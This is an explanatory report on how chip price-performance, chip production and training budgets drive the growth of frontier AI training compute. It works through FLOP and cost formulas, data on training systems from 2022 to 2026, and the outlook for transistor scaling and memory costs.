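# How chip improvement and training budgets limit the growth of frontier AI compute, and what that means for AI timelines

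## What a frontier training run is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training, in which the program repeatedly predicts the next token, or short piece of text, and after each batch the parameters are shifted slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. A frontier training run is the training of one of the largest models of its time, counted from the first training step to the finished model. It occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The amount of calculation in the largest runs, called training compute, has grown several-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more money and partly because chips improved. How long this growth can last depends on chips, factories and budgets, and affects when much more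 capable AI might arrive.

Compute matters because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which the error in predicting the next token falls as training compute rises. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Developers have acted on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each new whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, except GPT-5.

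The link between compute and capability is looser for any single skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. A model's skills also depend heavily on post-training, the later stages in which developers tune it for reasoning or for following instructions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Compute is therefore a poor way to predict which of two similar models will do better at a given task, though it is a fair guide to where the frontier as a whole is going.

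### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that chips perform during a training run. Each operation is called a FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which people often confuse with FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the usual formula for getting from one to the other. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, by the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average (the utilisation), and by the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 with a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and run them at 40% utilisation for three and a half months, or about 9.07 million seconds:

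100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 9.07 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 36 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The duration is typical of modern frontier runs, which last two to four months according to Erben and colleagues.

Utilisation is the uncertain number in the formula. A chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models. At those utilisations, the run above would come to 1.8 × 10²⁶ or 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller model, gives a measured average of about 21% for pre-training, the first and longest stage, with peaks of 31%, and only about 8% for one later stage. Post-training uses chips less fully than pre-training because the model has to write text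 one token at a time, in small batches, with frequent pauses to synchronise. As developers move more of their compute into post-training, the same chips will yield fewer FLOP over the same months.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The European Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so a developer can roughly double a run's FLOP count on the same chips by switching formats. Comparisons between runs or chips therefore make sense only when the format is stated.

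There is a second way to count, which needs no knowledge of the hardware. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is then roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, one of the Commission's examples, comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would be enough for a trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens. (For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

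Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the estimates still mostly fall within a factor of two of each other. A discrepancy of that size matters little here because successive model generations have differed by a factor of a hundred.

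There is also disagreement about which compute belongs to a training run. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discards, but excludes evaluations and experiments that only teach the researchers something. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data as well, because another developer could reuse it, though they concede that the AI Act lists it among the things that enhance a model. Under either rule, a run's FLOP count excludes most of the research that led up to it.

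Developers own and rent many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. The 100,000 chips in the example would make up about 6% of that total.

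### Three costs that go by one name

A run needs a training system, which consists of the chips, the network that connects them, the buildings and the power supply. A campus with 100,000 H100s costs about $5bn to build. Per chip, that is very roughly $34,000 for servers, $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for land, construction, cooling and power equipment.

After the three-and-a-half-month run, the developer still has a working data centre and can use it for experiments or to serve customers. The cost of the run is therefore the part of the system's value used up in those months, plus electricity. Rental prices give a quick estimate. The example run takes 252 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for such runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, it would cost $380m to $760m, around a tenth of the cost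 of the system.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, worked out the same quantity from the hardware upwards. Their data end in 2023, so the dollar figures are history by now, but the method has held up. They first take what the chips, servers and network cost to buy. They then assume that hardware loses value at the pace at which newer chips get better per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a loss of about 28% in twelve months. A run is liable for the loss that happens while it has the chips:

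amortised cost ≈ value at the start of the run × length of the run in years × 0.32

(The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10.) The formula doesn't include electricity. For a new $5bn system and a run of 105 days, it gives about $460m, which is within the range from rental prices. It applies the same rate to the buildings as to the chips, which overstates the cost of the buildings, but they are a small part of the total.

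For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800m to acquire and that the training run's share of that cost, plus energy, was $40m. The gap is wider here, at twenty to one, partly because that type of chip had been on the market since 2020 and, on their assumptions, had lost about two-fifths of its value before training began. Across the frontier models they studied, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. They did not count the cost of the data-centre building, maintenance staff or purchased training data.

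These amortised estimates are low, as the paper's own checks show. The paper also prices every run at cloud rental rates, which gives estimates about twice as high on average. For OPT-175B, a Meta model, the public logbook implies a cost of $1.98m, against $1.5m from the rental method and $0.7m from the amortised one. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the paper's best reconstruction of the true cost falls between the two estimates, nearer the amortised one. The paper puts the uncertainty on any single amortised estimate at a factor of three or four.

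The difference between the cost of building a training system and the cost of using it matters more for larger systems. Forecasters have discussed training systems costing $150bn for the late 2020s. By the formula above, a run of three to four months would use up $12bn to $16bn of such a system's value, so it would cost at least about $15bn. A company with only $15bn could not do the run unless someone else had paid the other $135bn, because the run needs the whole system at once and nobody has a spare one that size to rent out by the month. Whether funding for frontier training can keep growing therefore depends on whether someone will pay for the full $150bn system.

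AI developers often train their models on chips that another firm owns. OpenAI did not own significant amounts of compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and both it and Anthropic still rent most of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The cloud company records the construction cost as capital expenditure (capex) and the developer records the rent as an operating cost, so adding the two together counts the same chips twice.

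A third figure is the developer's whole compute bill, which is much larger than the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5bn on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500m, or 9.6%, went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Using stock-market filings, they made the same estimate for two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets, and found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher.

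Cottier and colleagues had earlier put all the compute behind a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI's 2024 ratio is nearer ten. Some of the gap is a matter of scope, since the older estimate covers the development of one model and the newer one a company's entire research programme, dead ends included. But the older evidence also came from models of the GPT-3 era, and it would be a mistake to use its multiplier for a frontier developer today. (Salaries are separate again. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues costed in full, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, with equity included.)

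Besides research, AI companies use compute for inference, which is running finished models for users. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, and that it has committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Even with total spending that high, final training runs could cost a few billion dollars or less.

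### Two ways to take a run apart

The formula for training compute begins with a number of chips, and there are two useful ways to explain where that number comes from. The first follows the money:

training compute = dollars spent on the system × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × duration

The $5bn system has a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so each dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying this by $5bn, 0.4 and 9.07 million seconds gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP again. This calculation uses the cost of building the system. The cost of the run already reflects its duration, so multiplying that cost by the duration would count it twice.

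The second way follows the silicon:

training compute = FLOP/s per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share going to one run × utilisation × duration

An H100 has about 800 square millimetres of processor, so its peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹² FLOP/s per square millimetre. Suppose that factories make two million of these chips, or 1.6 billion square millimetres of processor, and that 5% of them go into one training system. That system again has a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In reality, the share going to one run is small. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the leading developers.

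Both equations are true by definition, so they must agree at every date, and each can be used to check the other. For example, if Nvidia halves its profit margin, FLOP/s per dollar rises, but chip production does not immediately change. The same budget then buys a bigger system only if the buyer gets a larger share of the existing chips, or if the lower price eventually leads to more production. Forecasters who look only at budgets can miss this constraint, while those who look only at factory output can make the opposite mistake of assuming that all of it will be sold.

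In either equation the yearly growth factors multiply. Suppose that spending on the largest system doubles every year, that FLOP/s per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, and that utilisation and duration stay put. Compute then grows 2 × 1.4 × 1 × 1 = 2.8 times a year. If spending stops growing, its factor becomes 1 and drops out of the product, and compute grows 1.4 times a year. The figures are for illustration only:

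| Spending, per year | FLOP/s per dollar, per year | Compute, per year | Compute after four years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.4 | × 2.8 | × 61 | 8 months |
| × 2 | × 1 | × 2 | × 16 | 12 months |
| × 1 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 3.8 | 25 months |

When a factor stops growing, it stays at its current level. In the last row, the developer still spends as much as before on each new system, and compute still rises, but far more slowly. A factor that falls holds compute back more. If spending halves, chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year take about two years to bring compute back to where it was. A factor can also jump once and then stop. A developer who extends a run from three months to six doubles its compute that year, but gains nothing further from duration the year after unless the next run is longer still.

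## How fast training compute has grown and what drove the growth

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. This estimate comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI's page of running statistics, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Differences in the annual rate compound, so five years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end of that interval and by almost 8,000 at the high end.

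The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model when it came out in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute grew about 1,700-fold between the two models in a little over five years, or 4.3 times a year, which is near the bottom of the interval. A rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen, so Epoch AI fits its trend to the models that ranked in the top five by compute.

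### Where the estimates come from

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database of more than 3,700 models. Otherwise it estimates compute by one of the two methods above, from the hardware or from the operation count. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count two. Epoch AI also counts two. A factor-of-two error in a model's compute moves it about five months along the trend.

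In 2024 Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3 and comparing the results with estimates for later models. For GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023, growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵, against an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, against an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

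The estimated growth rate depends on which models and dates are included. Training compute for notable language models grew about 9.5x per year between 2017 and 2024, because they started small and caught up with the rest of AI. Growth for the largest language models settled at around 5x per year only after mid-2020, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1x to 7.3x for that period. For frontier models of every kind since 2018, Epoch AI's preferred estimate was 4.2x per year. That figure drops to 3.3x if the data include two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose training used huge amounts of compute on simulated games.

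There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model from 2026, so the record of individual runs effectively ends with Grok 4.

### The biggest models and the best models

The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which since 2024 have often not been the best. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new techniques improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on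 pre-training falls from $200m to $20m while spending on post-training stays at $2m. OpenAI could have tried the techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competition probably left it too little time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra data this would have required.

Other developers did much the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. If training compute had grown 5 times a year, it would have increased more than 50-fold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

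In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the lull to be short, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of every run, and tripling it would then mean nearly tripling the whole budget. OpenAI also had the means to return to larger runs, as its spending on research compute kept rising, from about $5bn in 2024 to a projected $9bn in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because there are no training compute estimates for 2026 models.

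### Three training systems, 2022 to 2026

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. They show up on satellite images, and their owners need building permits and a great deal of power. The growth of training systems is therefore easier to follow than the growth of the runs themselves. Three systems, two years apart, give a rough series:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4's cluster | Largest H100 campuses | Abilene, Texas |
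| Chips | about 24,000 A100s | 100,000 H100s | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells |
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed of system | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Cost to build | $0.8bn (hardware only) | $4–5bn | $22–28bn |
| Compute of a 3.5-month run at 40% utilisation | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

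The A100, the H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips. The chip count for GPT-4 comes from rumours and industry estimates of 20,000 to 25,000. Developers trained Grok 3 and probably GPT-4.5 on systems of the 2024 size. OpenAI uses the Abilene campus, which Oracle owns. The cost shown for Abilene assumes $4m per rack of 72 chips. The last row shows what each system could do in a typical training run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company has used all of Abilene for a single model.

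Abilene's chips have between 139 and 174 times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster, depending on how many there are. With 160 as a round figure, the growth over four years is

160^(1/4) ≈ 3.55 times a year

Training compute has grown faster than this because training runs have also become longer. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives almost exactly 5, though the periods differ and the match is partly luck.

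For the second half of the series there are enough prices to separate money from technology. Between 2024 and 2026 peak speed rose elevenfold, or about 3.3 times a year. The cost of the system rose from around $4.5bn to around $25bn, which is about 2.35 times a year. In 2024, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $45,000 with everything included. A Blackwell at Abilene costs about $55,600 on the same basis but is 2.5 times as fast, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $22,200. Price-performance has thus slightly more than doubled in two years, which is 1.42 times a year:

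2.35 (spending) × 1.42 (price-performance) ≈ 3.3

These factors are imprecise because the campuses' costs are uncertain. If the 2024 campus cost $4bn, spending grew 2.5 times a year and price-performance 1.33 times, and if it cost $5bn, the factors are 2.24 and 1.48. The cost of Abilene is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35bn for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each, which is no cheaper than in 2024. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, so it is not a direct check on Nvidia's prices. But if Abilene also cost $35bn, spending grew 2.8 times a year and price-performance only 1.2 times.

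The dates are approximate too. According to Epoch AI's data-centre records, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in early September 2024. Epoch projected that Abilene would reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Tenfold growth in 26 months is a factor of 2.9 a year, a little below 3.3.

The split for 2024 to 2026 does not hold for the full four years, when growth averaged 3.55 times a year. Systems grew faster from 2022 to 2024, at about 3.7 times a year. Hardware costs alone give a rough split for those first two years. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost $0.8bn, and the servers and network for 100,000 H100s cost about $4.4bn. On those figures, spending grew 2.3 times a year and price-performance 1.6 times. Budgets therefore grew at about the same pace in both halves of the series, and the slowdown came from price-performance. Part of the earlier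 gain in price-performance reflects the age of the A100, which had been on sale for two years when OpenAI trained GPT-4 on it.

### The same growth in silicon

The equation that follows the silicon splits the growth of training systems without any prices. A forecast from 2025 for the following three years put the yearly factors at

1.35 (speed per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) × 1.5 (share going to one run) ≈ 3.3

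In this breakdown, the amount of silicon in the largest system grows by 1.65 × 1.5, or about 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.35 for spending. Better use of each square millimetre contributes a further factor of 1.35 a year, close to the 1.42 for price-performance. The agreement is reassuring, but the three factors are one forecaster's judgement, not measurements. The forecaster expected the extra money to buy more chips partly because factories would make more and partly because buyers of the largest systems would take a larger share of the output. Growth from the larger share is limited, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

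### A wider sample

Three hand-picked systems are a thin basis for a trend. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, and they measured growth across the 57 that ranked in the top ten when they opened. The yearly growth factors, with 90% confidence intervals, were:

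| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | × 2.5 (2.4–2.7) |
| Number of chips | × 1.6 (1.5–1.8) |
| Performance per chip | × 1.6 (1.5–1.7) |
| Hardware cost, inflation-adjusted | × 1.9 (1.8–2.1) |
| Power | × 2.0 (1.6–2.2) |

The rate of 2.5 times a year is well below the 3.55 of the three-system series. One reason is that the top ten include government and university systems, which grew only 1.9 times a year, while company systems grew 2.7 times. Another is that the three-system series begins in 2022 and follows only the largest projects.

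Pilz and colleagues also compared the speed of company systems with the speed that the largest training runs required. Measured in the best number format each chip supports, the systems' speed grew 3.0 times a year and the required speed grew 3.4 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Throughout the period, the largest systems had about ten times the speed that the largest runs needed, so developers had plenty of room for experiments or bigger runs. The dataset's main weakness is that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

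In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, or grown 3.3 times a year. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and sites of xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta held it at different times. The trend is based on only about ten observations, and most of the capacities are inferred from a site's power supply and the usual efficiency of its owner's chips. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

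Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has since taken the record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. That is fifteen times the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024, or growth of about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should then reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If Hyperion opens on time, the record will have grown about 3 times a year since September 2024. However, a large site may not be a single training system, because its owner may use much of it to serve customers.

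### How much of the growth came from spending

Spending accounted for most of the growth on every measure that includes costs. Because growth factors multiply, a fair way to compare their contributions is to count doublings. Growth of 3.3 times a year is about 1.74 doublings. Spending growth of 2.35 times a year accounts for 1.23 of them, or 71%, and better price-performance accounts for the rest.

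| Measure | Total, per year | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest systems, 2022–2024 | × 3.7 | × 2.3 | × 1.6 | 65% |
| Largest systems, 2024–2026 | × 3.3 | × 2.35 | × 1.42 | 71% |
| Top-ten systems, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | × 2.5 | × 1.9 | × 1.3 | 70% |
| Frontier language-model runs, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | × 5 | × 3.5 | × 1.4 | 78% |

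The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. It counts longer runs as spending, because a run that occupies a system for more months uses up more of its value. The rows share some data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be. The cost figures are also rough. Pilz and colleagues expect their estimate for any one system to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time. A reasonable range for spending's share of compute growth is two-thirds to four-fifths, though the share for 2024 to 2026 would be about 85% if Abilene cost $35bn.

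Better chips look more important when growth is divided into the number of chips and the performance of each chip. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, but the cost per chip also rose by a factor of about 1.2 a year, so buyers paid extra for part of the improvement. Epoch AI found that in the training runs of 63 frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year and the speed of each chip by 1.41, with longer runs supplying the rest of the growth. Chip speed contributed the least of the three, even before accounting for higher chip prices.

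Budgets and chip prices also affect each other. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger systems, which produce more capable models, which attract users and more investment. Cheaper computing speeds up that cycle. If computing had not become cheaper, the same money would have bought weaker models, and investors might have invested less.

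## How fast chips improve per dollar

Between 2024 and 2026, each dollar spent on the largest training systems bought about 1.4 times as much speed every year. If budgets stopped growing, this improvement in price-performance would be the main thing still making those systems faster. It has three parts:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per mm² × FLOP/s per transistor × mm² per dollar

Transistors are the microscopic switches that make up a chip's arithmetic circuits. Manufacturers raise the first factor by making transistors smaller, so more fit on each square millimetre. Designers raise the second by getting more arithmetic out of the same number of transistors, for example with circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, or with less precise number formats. The third factor depends on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints dozens of processors at once. It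 also depends on everything else the buyer pays for, including memory, packaging, servers, networking and the seller's profit.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

The H100 has one processor die, a single piece of silicon of about 800 square millimetres. Its successor, Blackwell, has two dies of about that size in each chip. Together they reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, against 10¹⁵ for the H100, so each square millimetre became only 1.25 times as fast. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 version of Blackwell gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. That implies a price of about $37,000, or 1.42 times as much money for twice the silicon:

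1.25 (speed per mm²) × 1.41 (mm² per dollar) ≈ 1.76

More than half of the gain came from a lower price per unit of chip area. Wafer costs contributed little, because silicon is a tiny part of the chip's price. A December 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the production cost of the B200, a close relative of the GB200, at about $6,400, half of it for memory. Processor dies make up 13% to 14% of component costs across the industry. At that share, the B200's two processor dies would cost less than $900. The buyer pays about forty times that amount for the finished chip, and much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin.

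The equipment around each chip also became cheaper relative to the chip's speed. In 2024, a complete H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip. The chip itself sold for about $28,000, so everything else cost about $17,000. At Abilene, a complete system costs about $55,600 per Blackwell chip, including about $18,600 for everything except the chip. Spending per chip on servers, cables and buildings therefore rose only slightly, although a Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

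### What the trend figures measure

Several estimates of the long-run trend are in circulation. They differ mainly in what they count as the price:

| Measure | What the price covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, leading data-centre chips | One-eighth of a server with eight chips | × 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, hardware database | AI hardware | × 1.35 (1.25–1.47) |
| Pilz and colleagues, top-ten systems, 2019–2025 | Hardware of the whole system | × 1.3 |
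| H100 and Blackwell campuses, 2024–2026 | Everything, including buildings | × 1.42 |
| Epoch AI, chips sold, 2023–2025 | Chip only | × 1.49 (1.36–1.66) |

The first figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI used the second, 1.35, as an input when it estimated the longest training run worth doing. Both describe the hardware available, regardless of how much of it people bought. The brackets show 90% confidence intervals. Measured improvement also depends on the number format. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) tracks speed on 32-bit numbers, although most training now uses lower precision.

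Epoch AI's newest estimate, from August 2026, is that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought improved by 49% a year. Epoch divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

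Growth was very uneven around that average. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing the H100, then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell. Over such a short period, a fitted trend depends a good deal on when the jump falls. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.40 a year, noticeably less than the fitted 1.49. A longer comparison gives some support for the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also a factor of 1.49 a year. But that period includes the one-time introduction of dedicated matrix circuits.

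Some chips appear to offer far more performance per dollar than the average. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's GB300 at the prices Epoch AI uses, but much of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. An outside customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin.

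This evidence fits a central estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, with a range from 1.3 to 1.5. Over ten years, performance per dollar would grow 14-fold at the low end and 58-fold at the high end.

### Rubin

Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, gives a first indication of whether the trend is continuing. Nvidia advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers for inference. The training figure is about 35 × 10¹⁵, or 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for each of the two processor dies. A Blackwell die in the GB200 reaches 5 × 10¹⁵, so Rubin is 3.5 times as fast per die. Part of the gain comes from moving the communication circuits onto separate small dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the large ones.

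Rubin also costs more to run. A rack needs about 225 kW, against 140 kW for a GB200 rack, and one analyst's estimate is that a data centre of a given power capacity will cost about 20% more per year. An hour on a Rubin die would then cost about 1.9 times as much as an hour on a Blackwell die:

3.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.8

This is about 1.35 times a year over the roughly two years between the generations, in line with the older trend. The costs are projections, not what buyers have actually paid. The comparison is also for 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia concentrated Rubin's gains in low-precision formats, so a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers will gain less.

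### How much further transistors can shrink

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, originally stated it in terms of the number of transistors at the lowest cost per transistor. In that form it ended some time ago, although transistor density kept rising. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and by 2023 had risen back to where it was in about 2005.

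Speed per square millimetre has grown about 1.35 times a year, and one forecaster attributes 1.25 times of that to density and only 1.1 times to chip design. He expects density growth to slow to between 1.1 and 1.2 times a year on conventional technology. Allowing for a possible breakthrough, he expects speed per square millimetre to grow about 1.25 times a year until 2045, if very advanced AI has not arrived by then. Cheaper manufacturing and lower margins would keep price-performance growing about 1.4 times a year, or about 1.3 times if margins did not fall.

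The published plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI processors, suggest an even sharper slowdown in density. TSMC began mass production of its 2 nm process at the end of 2025. (Process names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.) By TSMC's figures, this process fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than its 3 nm predecessor. A variant called A16, planned for late 2026, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and increases density by up to another 10%. In 2025 TSMC announced a 1.4 nm process, A14, planned for 2028 and a little over 20% denser than 2 nm. Density grows by less than 10% a year both from 3 nm to 2 nm and from 2 nm to A14.

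Wafer prices have risen faster than transistor density. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports in 2025 put a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000 and a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000. At those prices, a transistor on the 2 nm process costs about 30% more. The increase matters less for AI chips, because the dies are a small part of their price. A 50% rise in the cost of the silicon would add about $450 to the cost of making a B200, which a buyer may gladly pay for transistors that use less power.

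Factories print circuits onto wafers with light. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, has a newer type called High-NA that can print finer features. These machines are very expensive, and TSMC said in 2025 that it could make chips on its A14 process without them. High-NA is therefore still available for later processes, although each further step will probably cost more than the last.

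The physical limits on chips' energy efficiency are further off than forecasts of an imminent end to transistor shrinking imply. Efficiency matters because a chip that gets too hot cannot run at full speed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates the least energy that today's kind of transistor and its wiring could need for each operation. Its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023, which would take about 16 years if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 each year. The estimate is very uncertain, and the paper does not show that chips can reach this limit at a reasonable price.

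Designers can also add transistors without shrinking them, by stacking layers of circuits. The Asterisk article predicted that stacking and advanced packaging, the factory step that joins several dies and their memory into one chip, could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Blackwell, which joins two dies, is a modest example of this packaging. But each layer still has to be manufactured, and stacked layers are harder to cool.

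### Memory is now the largest component cost

Most of the component cost of an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimated the component costs of the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon designed:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
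| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Uncertainty in memory prices alone means the late 2025 share could be anywhere from 60% to 67%. Total spending on components rose from about $22bn in 2024 to $52bn in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20bn of the increase, partly because each chip now carries more memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB for the previous generation's H200.

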